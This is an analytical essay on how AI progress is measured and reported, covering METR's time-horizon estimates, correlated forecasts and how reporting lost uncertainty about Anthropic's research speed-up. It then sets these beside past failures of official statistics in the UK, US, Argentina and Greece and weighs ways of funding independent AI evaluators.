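METR pointed out that Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" when it argued in February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low. This matters in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and nobody says yes. If all 20 answered, the share of similar employees who would say yes could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If five of them never replied, the limit rises to 18%, even assuming those five think like the rest.

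Tests also leave gaps when models become too good for them, and evaluators then have to rely more on developers. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

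Anthropic handled a similar gap better in August. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements, and that it lowered its confidence in its own assessment. It could have presented the flat scores as reassuring.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR has limited capacity and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. Readers who assume that the highest point on the chart is the world's best model may therefore underestimate what AI can do. Readers of incident databases can easily make the same mistake, because a month with few recorded incidents may only mean that the database captured a smaller share of them.

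### From human timings to a time horizon

The time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, is probably the most widely reused number in AI forecasting. METR tells donors that the measure is "now central to forecasts" of when AI will transform society. The AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

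METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody tries the task or nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates the time.

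AI models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds are even. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the odds on a one-hour task are 12^0.6, or about 4.4 to 1, which is an 82% chance. Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in March 2026, was in roughly this position. Its horizon was 12 hours at 50% success but only a little over one hour at 80%.

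METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within about three times the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within four times. METR also thinks its human times are generally too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

There are also very few long tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced a new set of 228 tasks, up from 170. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and people had timed just 5 of those. None was longer than 30 hours. The resulting time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper limit with the old tasks had been 21 hours, so this was an improvement.

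With so few tasks, a handful of results can move the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, gives an example from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because its failure on every two-to-four-hour task pulled the whole curve down.

METR tried several changes to its analysis of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
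|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that anyone can look up | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving those out and adjusting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Giving the model credit for more short tasks lowers its time horizon, because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% success up to longer task lengths. The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The adjustment for errors is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

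METR has acknowledged these limits. It found that most reasonable alternatives stayed within its "very wide" published intervals, and that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on the results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November that added much longer tasks.

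Timing the long tasks properly would not have cost much. If the 26 untimed tasks averaged 12 hours, three attempts at each at $100 an hour would have cost about $94,000. Since METR's recent fundraising, a lack of money alone no longer explains why these times are missing. Finding specialists who will spend a day or two on a task is probably harder than finding the money, and a failed attempt doesn't give a completion time.

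### New tasks read as faster progress

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used the original 170 tasks. The horizon of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on those tasks and every 131 days on the new set. Both trends use mostly the same models, but METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

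Shortening a horizon's doubling time from 165 days to 131 raises its forecast growth over two years from about 21-fold to about 48-fold.

*METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, mentioned the new tasks but treated faster progress as the most important news in the update. It put the growth at about tenfold a year and took this as a sign that human-level AI might be about three years away. But METR's old tasks already showed a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, which is also about tenfold a year. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely changed from 196 days, though METR did not retest the earliest models. Progress probably sped up, since both sets of tasks show it, but the update was not evidence of a further increase.

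Part of the speed-up may also come from how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, so models passed through this easier range during the period when the trend appeared to accelerate.

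Other errors matter less to forecasters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. METR's adjustment for errors in task lengths lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, so it is hard to say whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

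If every measured horizon is twice its true value, a forecast of when a particular horizon will be reached will be off by only one doubling, or about four months. But the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every year of the forecast. If METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, that could distort the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

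### What each user kept

The International AI Safety Report gives a time horizon of two and a half hours at 50% success, along with the much shorter horizon at 80%. Including both makes it hard to misread the first figure as a claim that AI can reliably complete tasks of that length. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the report. But an annual report can't stay current with a figure that doubles every few months. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

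The AI Futures Project's original model applied METR's coding horizons to the much harder question of how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, would produce an AI that a company valued more than its human programmers. The forecasters had to choose the horizon at which that would happen. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, because the test tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland and his co-authors acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon was right, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

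Journalists usually keep less of the detail in their sources. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete doubled in that time, which doesn't necessarily make AI twice as good at other tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to predict when AI will do real research jobs, but less of one for METR, which had already written that horizons across all valuable work would "range over several orders of magnitude". Naam's extrapolations also came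 from Epoch AI's index, not from METR's tests of the models in question.

In November, Newsroom America and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) both said that METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months. METR's headline figure at the time was seven months, and four months is closer to its later result for models released since 2023. The two stories agreed, perhaps because both writers relied on the same coverage, so a reader who compared them would not have caught the error.

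### One source counted several times

The value of agreement depends on how far the sources share their errors. Suppose there are k estimates of the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n completely independent estimates it would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

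effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If five reports have a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent reports is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding fifteen more reports of the same kind raises it only to 1.6. It cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, however many reports there are.

Averaging forecasts can cancel out their separate errors, but not an error they all share. Suppose that some kind of AI will arrive in 2030, but five forecasters all use a trend that makes the date two years too early. Their separate errors are +1, −1, +0.5, −0.5 and 0 years, so their forecasts range from 2027 to 2029 and average 2028. The separate errors have cancelled, but the average is still two years too early. The forecasts are also close enough together to seem reliable, although none of them gives the correct date.

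Epoch AI warned of this kind of error when it found that AI progress had sped up on three metrics. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and AI companies have focused their training. All three could therefore show a speedup even if progress on other kinds of work had not sped up.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast used six methods to predict when AI would be able to replace a leading company's human researchers. Lifland and colleagues reported these results:

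| Method | What it relies on | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecasting model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | METR's study of Anthropic | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of progress in research judgment | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in speed-up per point of Epoch's index | Self-reported speed-ups; Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
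| Trend in how much research AI does | Anthropic's graph of its own research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | The assumption that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up staff | Self-reported speed-ups | Mid-2028 |

Five of the six methods give a date in 2027, but two of them use self-reported speed-ups and much of the other evidence is about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Nobody has measured the correlation between the methods. As an illustration, a correlation of 0.6 would make the six equivalent to 6 / 4, or 1.5, independent forecasts, and a correlation of 0.3 would make them equivalent to 2.4.

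Forecasts that use similar data or build on each other can add to the impression of agreement. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on automated research and concluded that the company's research might be almost fully automated by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". Lifland and his co-authors used a trend from the same kind of Anthropic data. The AI Futures timelines model was partly based on METR's time horizons, and in a February progress report METR (2026) presented a researcher's simplified version of that model. Someone who counted METR's measurements, the AI Futures forecast and the METR researcher's forecast as three separate sources would be counting the time horizons more than once.

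### How the acceleration estimate lost its uncertainty

METR's November estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3, covered only well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

On the first day, AP (2026) reported in the summary of its story that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Newsroom America later wrote that AI might be accelerating Anthropic's progress by a factor of two, which keeps some doubt but attributes all of the acceleration to AI.

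Mowshowitz kept the range of 1.3 to 3 but labelled it "CI", short for confidence interval, which makes it look like the result of a calculation. The range was a looser judgment about all the evidence, with no stated probability. METR's 95% interval was for its main benchmark analysis.

Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. That week, Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounded, a "naive extrapolation" implied superintelligence within a year. A headline could easily omit "naive", which is an important qualifier.

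Lifland and his co-authors quoted METR's range and its 80% guess at the top of their forecast, then turned them into a single figure, a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. A simple way to get there is to treat the causes as multiplying:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. The forecasters also ran a version that assumed AI had already sped up progress 1.2-fold by May. If the low end of METR's range is right, Anthropic's speedup in November was only about what that version assumed for six months earlier.

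Companies can also leave uncertainty out of the estimates they publish. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but treated this as a close call in its private report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Benzinga's readers learned that Anthropic had become less confident, but they could not learn how close its estimate was to two.

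### Do careful forecasters allow for weak sources?

Competent aggregators might correct for weak sources by giving them less weight. The AI Futures Project is a good test of this because it publishes its methods in detail.

Its August update supports the reply. The forecasters wrote that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", and they added two other methods, one based on company revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. When Anthropic's staff survey and METR's study gave very different speed-ups, Kokotajlo chose a figure between them. But the programmer method still depended on measurements from METR and Anthropic, so only the revenue method added a clearly different kind of evidence.

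The November update is less reassuring because it in effect treats METR's estimate as correct. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by that month. The forecasters then kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

A forecaster who fully trusted the model would have moved much less. Suppose METR had a 70% chance of reporting a result like this if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 15% chance if it was lower. Starting from 4%, the probability that the speed-up was really that large would be

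(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 16%

The 70% and 15% are invented, and a result this surprising is also a good reason to doubt the model. The forecasters did doubt it and spent part of the update looking for its mistakes. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, noted that self-reported speed-ups could be too high, and based their overall forecasts on more than the filtered model. Still, they named METR's report as the biggest single reason they changed their minds.

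Forecasters could not have worked out the right discount from the public text. It depends on how easily METR could have been wrong, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence about that. With 2%, for example, instead of 15%, the same calculation gives 59%.

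## What happened when official statistics lost money or independence

Governments, banks and employers relied on official statistics long before anyone measured AI, so there is a better record of what happens when statisticians run short of money or come under pressure. Statisticians who are short of money still try to get the right answer, but they have less data to work with. Interference occurs when someone with power over statisticians changes their answer or punishes them for giving it.

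### The UK Labour Force Survey

The UK's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The survey's response rate fell from 79% in 1993 to 36% just before the pandemic, and to a low of 17.4% in 2023, according to Civil Service World's *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing*. A member of the House of Lords put the 2023 rate at about 14.5%, probably using a different definition, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Office for National Statistics* (2025).

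Most of this decline was gradual and had little to do with money, but *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* traced the final drop to budget decisions at ONS. The office had underspent in 2021–22, so the next year its managers let some teams spend more than their allocation. Those teams spent so much that ONS had to cut budgets across the organisation mid-year, including for household surveys, which had not overspent. That left too few interviewers. In July 2023 ONS dropped the extra households it had added to the sample during the pandemic, and in October it suspended the series.

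ONS figures imply that the survey had 84,062 responses in the last quarter of 2019 and 44,238 in the third quarter of 2023, including some that ONS imputed. If nothing else had changed, random error would have grown by a factor of

√(84,062 / 44,238) = 1.38

For example, a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points on the unemployment rate would have grown to 0.41. The sample also became less representative. People aged 50 and over made up 60.2% of respondents in 2023, compared with 46.9% of people in the 2021 census.

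The Bank of England needs to know how many people are out of work when it sets interest rates, but a survey like this makes it hard to tell a small rise in unemployment from noise. A House of Commons committee questioned ONS about how the survey's problems affected forecasts by the Bank, the Treasury and the Office for Budget Responsibility. Allwork.Space reported in August 2026 that the Bank and private economists had criticised the survey as an unreliable guide to the labour market. They could still consult payroll tax records and benefit claimant counts, but neither measures unemployment in the same way.

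ONS was not short of money overall. Its budgets from 2022–23 included about £395 million for three flagship programmes. One of them, a £178 million data service, attracted few government analysts from outside ONS. Devereux blamed most of the failures on ONS's own choices, including a preference for new projects over routine production and senior managers' reluctance to hear bad news. A bigger total budget might not have saved the survey. Anyone who funds AI measurement could make the same mistake by paying for a new dashboard but not for an editor to maintain the database behind it.

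Money repaired much of the damage. ONS hired 250 interviewers, an increase of 16%, according to its improvement update. By the third quarter of 2025, the survey had 75,757 responses, 90% of the 2019 level, and the share of respondents aged 50 and over had fallen to 52.3%. But 23.6% of working-age respondents reported a disability, slightly more than in 2023 and far above the census figure of 15.3%, and ONS has no suitable up-to-date benchmark for correcting this. More interviews reduced random error but did not remove this possible source of nonresponse bias.

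The survey is still vulnerable to staff shortages. In early 2026 ONS again had too few telephone interviewers for a time, which slightly affected its estimates of hours worked. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) gives November 2027 as the earliest date for the replacement survey to take over, four years after the suspension. Until then ONS has to run both surveys, and each takes staff from the other.

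### The US consumer price index

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects roughly 100,000 prices of goods and services and 8,000 rents a month to measure inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bureau's workforce shrank 20.5%, from 2,321 in the 2024 budget year to 1,846 in July 2026, and that its budget buys 20.5% less than in 2009.

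In April 2025 BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah. It dropped Buffalo, New York, in June and suspended about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas. When a price is missing, the bureau imputes (estimates) it from other prices, preferably for the same kind of item in the same area. If there aren't any, it uses prices from outside that group, a method called different-cell imputation.

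Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported that different-cell imputation supplied 9% of imputed prices in February 2025 and 36% in August. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) shows that the share reached 40% in December 2025 and was still 38% in October 2026. These are shares of imputed prices only, so if a tenth of all prices were imputed, a 38% share would mean that about 4% of the prices in the index came from this weaker method.

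To check the effect on accuracy, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculated past inflation without the three dropped cities. *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) reports the results for 77 months. The recalculated annual rate matched the published rate in 52 months, was 0.1 percentage points higher in 14, and was 0.1 points lower in 11. The average difference was less than 0.01 points.

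That result is reassuring about the loss of three fairly small cities, but the simulation did not include the 15% cut everywhere else, which removed far more prices. BLS also did not measure the effect on local figures or particular items. Figures for individual cities can get much noisier even when the national average stays accurate.

A government shutdown caused a clearer error. BLS could not collect any rents in October 2025, and it normally calculates the monthly change in rent as

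monthly change = (rent now / rent six months earlier)^(1/6)

With no new rents, the bureau's rules required it to reuse April's, which made the ratio 1 and the monthly change zero. Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics later tried four other ways of filling the gap. The official figure for annual rent inflation in March 2026 was 2.56%, but the alternatives gave between 2.81% and 3.11%. BLS visited the same homes again in April 2026, and rents appeared to rise 0.49% that month because the index was catching up, not because a new trend had begun.

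BLS knew that zero was unrealistic. But it had little time, an untested change might have looked like manipulation, and a new method would have required public consultation. The bureau accepted a temporary error of a known kind to protect its reputation for following its own rules. That was reasonable for an agency whose head the president had dismissed two months earlier, and it was possible only because the bureau already had written rules.

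### The Demographic and Health Surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys supply data on births, child deaths and disease in poorer countries. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had funded the programme since 1984 and supported more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). The US government ended the programme on 24 February 2025.

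The cancellation stopped more than two dozen surveys that were already under way. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* gives the value of the lost contract as $236.8 million for 2024 to 2029. In July the Gates Foundation promised $39 million over three years. If both sums were spread evenly, annual funding would have fallen from about $47 million to $13 million:

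13 / 47.4 = 27%

The real fall was probably smaller, because other donors and some of the countries paid to finish selected surveys. The DHS Program has kept its website and archive open and its data free. Fieldwork costs much more than running an archive, so the supply of new data suffered more than access to existing data. In some countries, DHS surveys are the only ones that represent the whole population.

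USAID cancelled its funding as part of much wider cuts to foreign aid, not because it disliked the findings. Rules against donor influence would not have helped, because USAID was not trying to influence anything. Epoch AI gets nearly all its itemised donations from Coefficient Giving, so the same could happen to it even if that donor never interferes with an estimate.

The rescue also made the Gates Foundation the programme's largest donor. The foundation's grant is due to end in 2028, and PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* reports that speakers at a May 2026 meeting said funding gaps remained.

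### Argentina's price index

In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who was in charge of consumer price data at INDEC, the national statistics institute. *Doubts on price data grow in Argentina* reported at the time that her replacement was close to the economy minister and to the official responsible for controlling prices. Other technical staff who had allegedly refused to change their methods also lost their jobs.

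INDEC reported inflation of 8.5% for 2007. A group of its displaced experts put the true figure at 22%, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). If they were right, a worker whose pay rose in line with the official index would have lost about 11% of its purchasing power in one year:

1.085 / 1.22 = 0.89

These experts had good reason to be angry with INDEC, so their estimate needed an outside check. Cavallo (2013) provided one in *Online and Official Price Indexes* by collecting prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. Including several countries made the test much stronger, because if online prices matched official inflation elsewhere but not in Argentina, the online method was unlikely to be the problem.

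The Economist's *Don't lie to me, Argentina* (2012) announced that the magazine would stop printing the inflation figure from INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, and use one from PriceStats, a company that tracks online prices. The magazine expected the government to object that poor people may not shop online, but said PriceStats' figures had closely matched reliable official ones in countries such as Brazil.

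Private inflation estimates multiplied because people needed a replacement for the false official index. One consultant told GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* that nobody had paid a consultancy for an estimate before 2007, because everyone trusted the official one. The false index misled those who still used it and imposed costs on those who had to replace it.

INDEC suspended the index in December 2015. *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016) rebuilds a continuous record by joining the official figures up to 2007 to online prices from then on. This was possible only because someone had been saving the prices all along, since supermarkets do not keep old web pages for economists. AI companies may not keep old models available for evaluators either.

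### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece's government published unreliable deficit figures before its debt crisis. In August 2010, Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the International Monetary Fund, became president of the country's newly independent statistics agency, ELSTAT. That November, ELSTAT revised the 2009 deficit up from 13.6% to 15.4% of national income. EU institutions and successive Greek governments accepted the agency's figures, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025).

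Greek prosecutors nonetheless pursued Georgiou for years. A court sentenced Georgiou to two years in prison for not putting the corrected figures to a vote, according to the International Statistical Institute, or ISI (2025). Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, the head of a statistics office has sole responsibility for publishing its figures, so there should have been no vote. Greek courts also found Georgiou liable for "simple slander", which can mean making a true statement that damages someone's reputation (Amstat News, 2023).

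In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial on the breach of duty charge. In May 2023 the Greek Supreme Court annulled the slander ruling, and in 2025 it agreed to reopen the breach of duty case. The American Statistical Association (2025) dated the new proceedings to 19 September 2025, almost 15 years after Georgiou published the figures.

Greece's published numbers, unlike Argentina's, were sound and stayed in use. The harm fell on the statistician, and probably on others who saw that honest work could be punished. Checking the statistics would not have revealed this harm, just as reading published AI evaluations does not reveal a report that an evaluator decided was too risky to write.

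### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025, BLS estimated that US employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 (Newsday, 2026). Within hours, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, alleging without evidence that the figures were manipulated. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 (Fortune, 2025).

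BLS revises its job estimates because some employers answer late. A large revision may point to a problem with early responses, but an honest agency also makes large revisions when better data arrive. The bureau later changed its July estimate by only 1,000, to 72,000.

Trump's first choice as a replacement was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a frequent critic of BLS. Economists across the political spectrum objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination, according to Fox Business' *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*. The next nominee, Brett Matsumoto, had worked at BLS since 2015. At the confirmation hearing in June 2026, Matsumoto contradicted the president by testifying that the bureau's data had not been fabricated (Miami Herald, 2026). The Senate confirmed Matsumoto 51 to 47 in August, in a single vote on dozens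 of nominees (Mutikani, 2026). By then, BLS had gone just over a year without a permanent head.

There is no public evidence that anyone changed a BLS figure during that time. The economist Heidi Shierholz argued in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that staff would expose direct meddling, and that lost trust and withheld resources might do more harm in the long run.

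The share of US adults who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 55% in August and 52% in September, according to polling for the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). Three polls are too few to separate the effect of the dismissal from that of other events that summer. But distrust can make a shortage of data worse, because people who don't trust an agency may not answer its questions. The response rate for the US agriculture department's March survey of farmers' planting plans fell from 44% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, and a department official blamed a lack of trust.

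Officials can also interfere with statistics by withholding money, without altering any figures. Congress gave the National Center for Education Statistics $315 million for 2025, but Pierson and colleagues found in a budget document that the Education Department and the White House budget office had agreed to spend only $154 million of it. The centre's staff fell from about 100 in 2024 to 12 in July 2026, and it stopped producing many of its statistics.

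### Which protections worked

The broadest defence against these problems is the UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, ten rules that the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994. They require agencies to choose methods on professional grounds, explain their sources and methods, give everyone equal access to results, and keep individual answers confidential. They also allow agencies to correct people who misuse their figures. The principles have no means of enforcement. When the UN General Assembly endorsed them in January 2014, Argentina's government had been publishing false inflation figures for seven years.

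| Protection | What it should prevent | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| UN Fundamental Principles | Politicians choosing methods or results | Argentina's government ignored them |
| Release dates fixed in advance | Officials delaying bad news or giving friends an early look | BLS released some data early or improperly in 2024; the 2025 shutdown stopped the October price survey |
| Published revisions | Agencies hiding mistakes | Trump treated revisions as a sign of fraud |
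| Quality labels | Users trusting weak data | UK labour statistics lost theirs only after ONS had suspended the series |
| Legal power to compel answers | Low response | It does not cover the UK Labour Force Survey or most US price collection |
| Legal independence of the chief statistician | Pressure on individuals | Greek courts punished Georgiou for using it; Trump could still dismiss McEntarfer |

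Some of these protections are useful, even though the cases in the table are failures. Compulsory surveys are the best example. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Systemic Review of ONS Economic Statistics* (2025) reports that ONS's compulsory business surveys kept their response rates up while the Labour Force Survey was losing respondents. The regulator still saw a growing risk to the quality of the business surveys, since companies that are required to answer may do so carelessly.

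Quality labels do more good after a failure than before it. The Office for Statistics Regulation suspended the label for the Crime Survey for England and Wales in July 2022, which gave ONS a specific problem to solve. It restored the label in October 2024, once ONS had shown that respondents were about as representative as before the pandemic. The regulator's *Maintaining and restoring quality* accepts that respondents can be as representative even when the response rate is lower. ONS does not plan to seek the label again for the Labour Force Survey, which it intends to replace.

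BLS had published in advance how it would handle problems, which helped it in October 2025. A critic could call its rent figure wrong, but could not plausibly claim that staff had invented a method to please the president. Revisions offer similar protection if the public expects them. After a large change to its corn harvest estimate, the agriculture department now plans to explain statistical uncertainty in plain language and compare its early forecasts with final estimates every year.

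Legal independence protects a statistical agency only if the government follows the law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the methods that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may use to protect people's privacy. Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines a 2018 law and a later regulation that leave these decisions to the statistical agencies.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

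Official statistics are an imperfect comparison for AI measurement because a statistical office can sometimes compel companies to answer, whereas METR or Epoch AI can only ask. California's collision reports for self-driving cars are the closest equivalent to a compulsory business survey of AI harm, but they cover only one technology in one state. Still, legal power explains only part of the difference, since unemployment and inflation figures also depend heavily on people who are free to refuse.

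Stable definitions and outside benchmarks probably matter more. ONS could tell that its sample was too old by comparing it with the census. Cavallo could test Argentina's index because anyone can look up the price of milk. No census of AI harms exists, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how fast its research is going. A failure like the UK's or Argentina's could therefore go unnoticed for longer in AI measurement.

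Long series also help, because statisticians can compare a sudden change with decades of ordinary variation. Cavallo and Bertolotto could build on official prices going back to 1943. METR's time horizons cover only models released since 2019, and METR has already changed the set of tasks, so it is harder to tell whether a sudden change is a real acceleration, a change of method or an error.

Organizations that measure AI are also much smaller than statistical offices, so a cut that would make an office's figures less precise could end an AI data series. BLS lost a fifth of its staff and still had 1,846 people, enough to publish most of its figures on time. The AI Incident Database lists one person on its editing team.

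AI measurers have one advantage over official statistics agencies because most are private organisations, spread across several countries. No president can dismiss the heads of METR and Epoch AI. Argentina's experience also suggests that private measurers are valuable when a government cannot be trusted, provided they can collect the data without its permission. AI measurers can collect incident reports and test public models without a government's permission, but they need the company's permission to test unreleased models.

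Public money would free evaluators from depending on AI companies, but it would make them depend on governments, which buy AI systems, compete for AI investment and use AI in war. If a US agency ran the AI Incident Database, for example, its head would have to decide whether to record the US strike on an Iranian primary school, knowing that the president had fired McEntarfer over a jobs report.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already depend on governments in this way. A fixed publication calendar would make it harder for those governments to hold back an awkward test result. Giving each body's head sole responsibility for publication would also help, though the same rule did not protect Georgiou. Neither rule would guarantee funding, and in the UK, in US price collection and in the Demographic and Health Surveys, a shortage of money did more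 damage than interference.

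## Ways of paying for measurement, and the evidence for each

Anyone who funds AI measurement has to keep paying for years without influencing the results. Five funding arrangements are in use or under discussion, and none fully meets both requirements.

| Who pays | Who chooses the measurer | Who can end the money | What is likely to go unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor, when a grant runs out | Routine upkeep; anything that needs a company's permission |
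| Public budgets | The government | Ministers or legislators | The government's own uses of AI |
| The tested company | The company | The company, by hiring someone else | Whatever the company would rather not ask about |
| Users or insurers | The customer or insurer | The same customer or insurer | Harm to outsiders; disasters too large to insure |
| A pooled levy | A fund administrator | Legislators | Anything outside the law's definition of what to test |

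Philanthropy already supports Epoch AI, METR and the main expert surveys. A foundation can fund a new kind of test within months, whereas a levy requires legislation. The weakness of philanthropy is that nobody can make a donor continue. Donors can reduce this risk by promising several years of general support and a year's notice before stopping, but the organisations that depend on the money can rarely insist on these terms.

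A government can spend more on measurement. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at over 100, compared with 21 to 50 employees at METR. The main danger of government funding is political pressure, though having institutes in several countries gives some protection. Public pay scales are another problem. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that it may be wise to shield the body that oversees evaluators from government salary caps as well as from political shifts.

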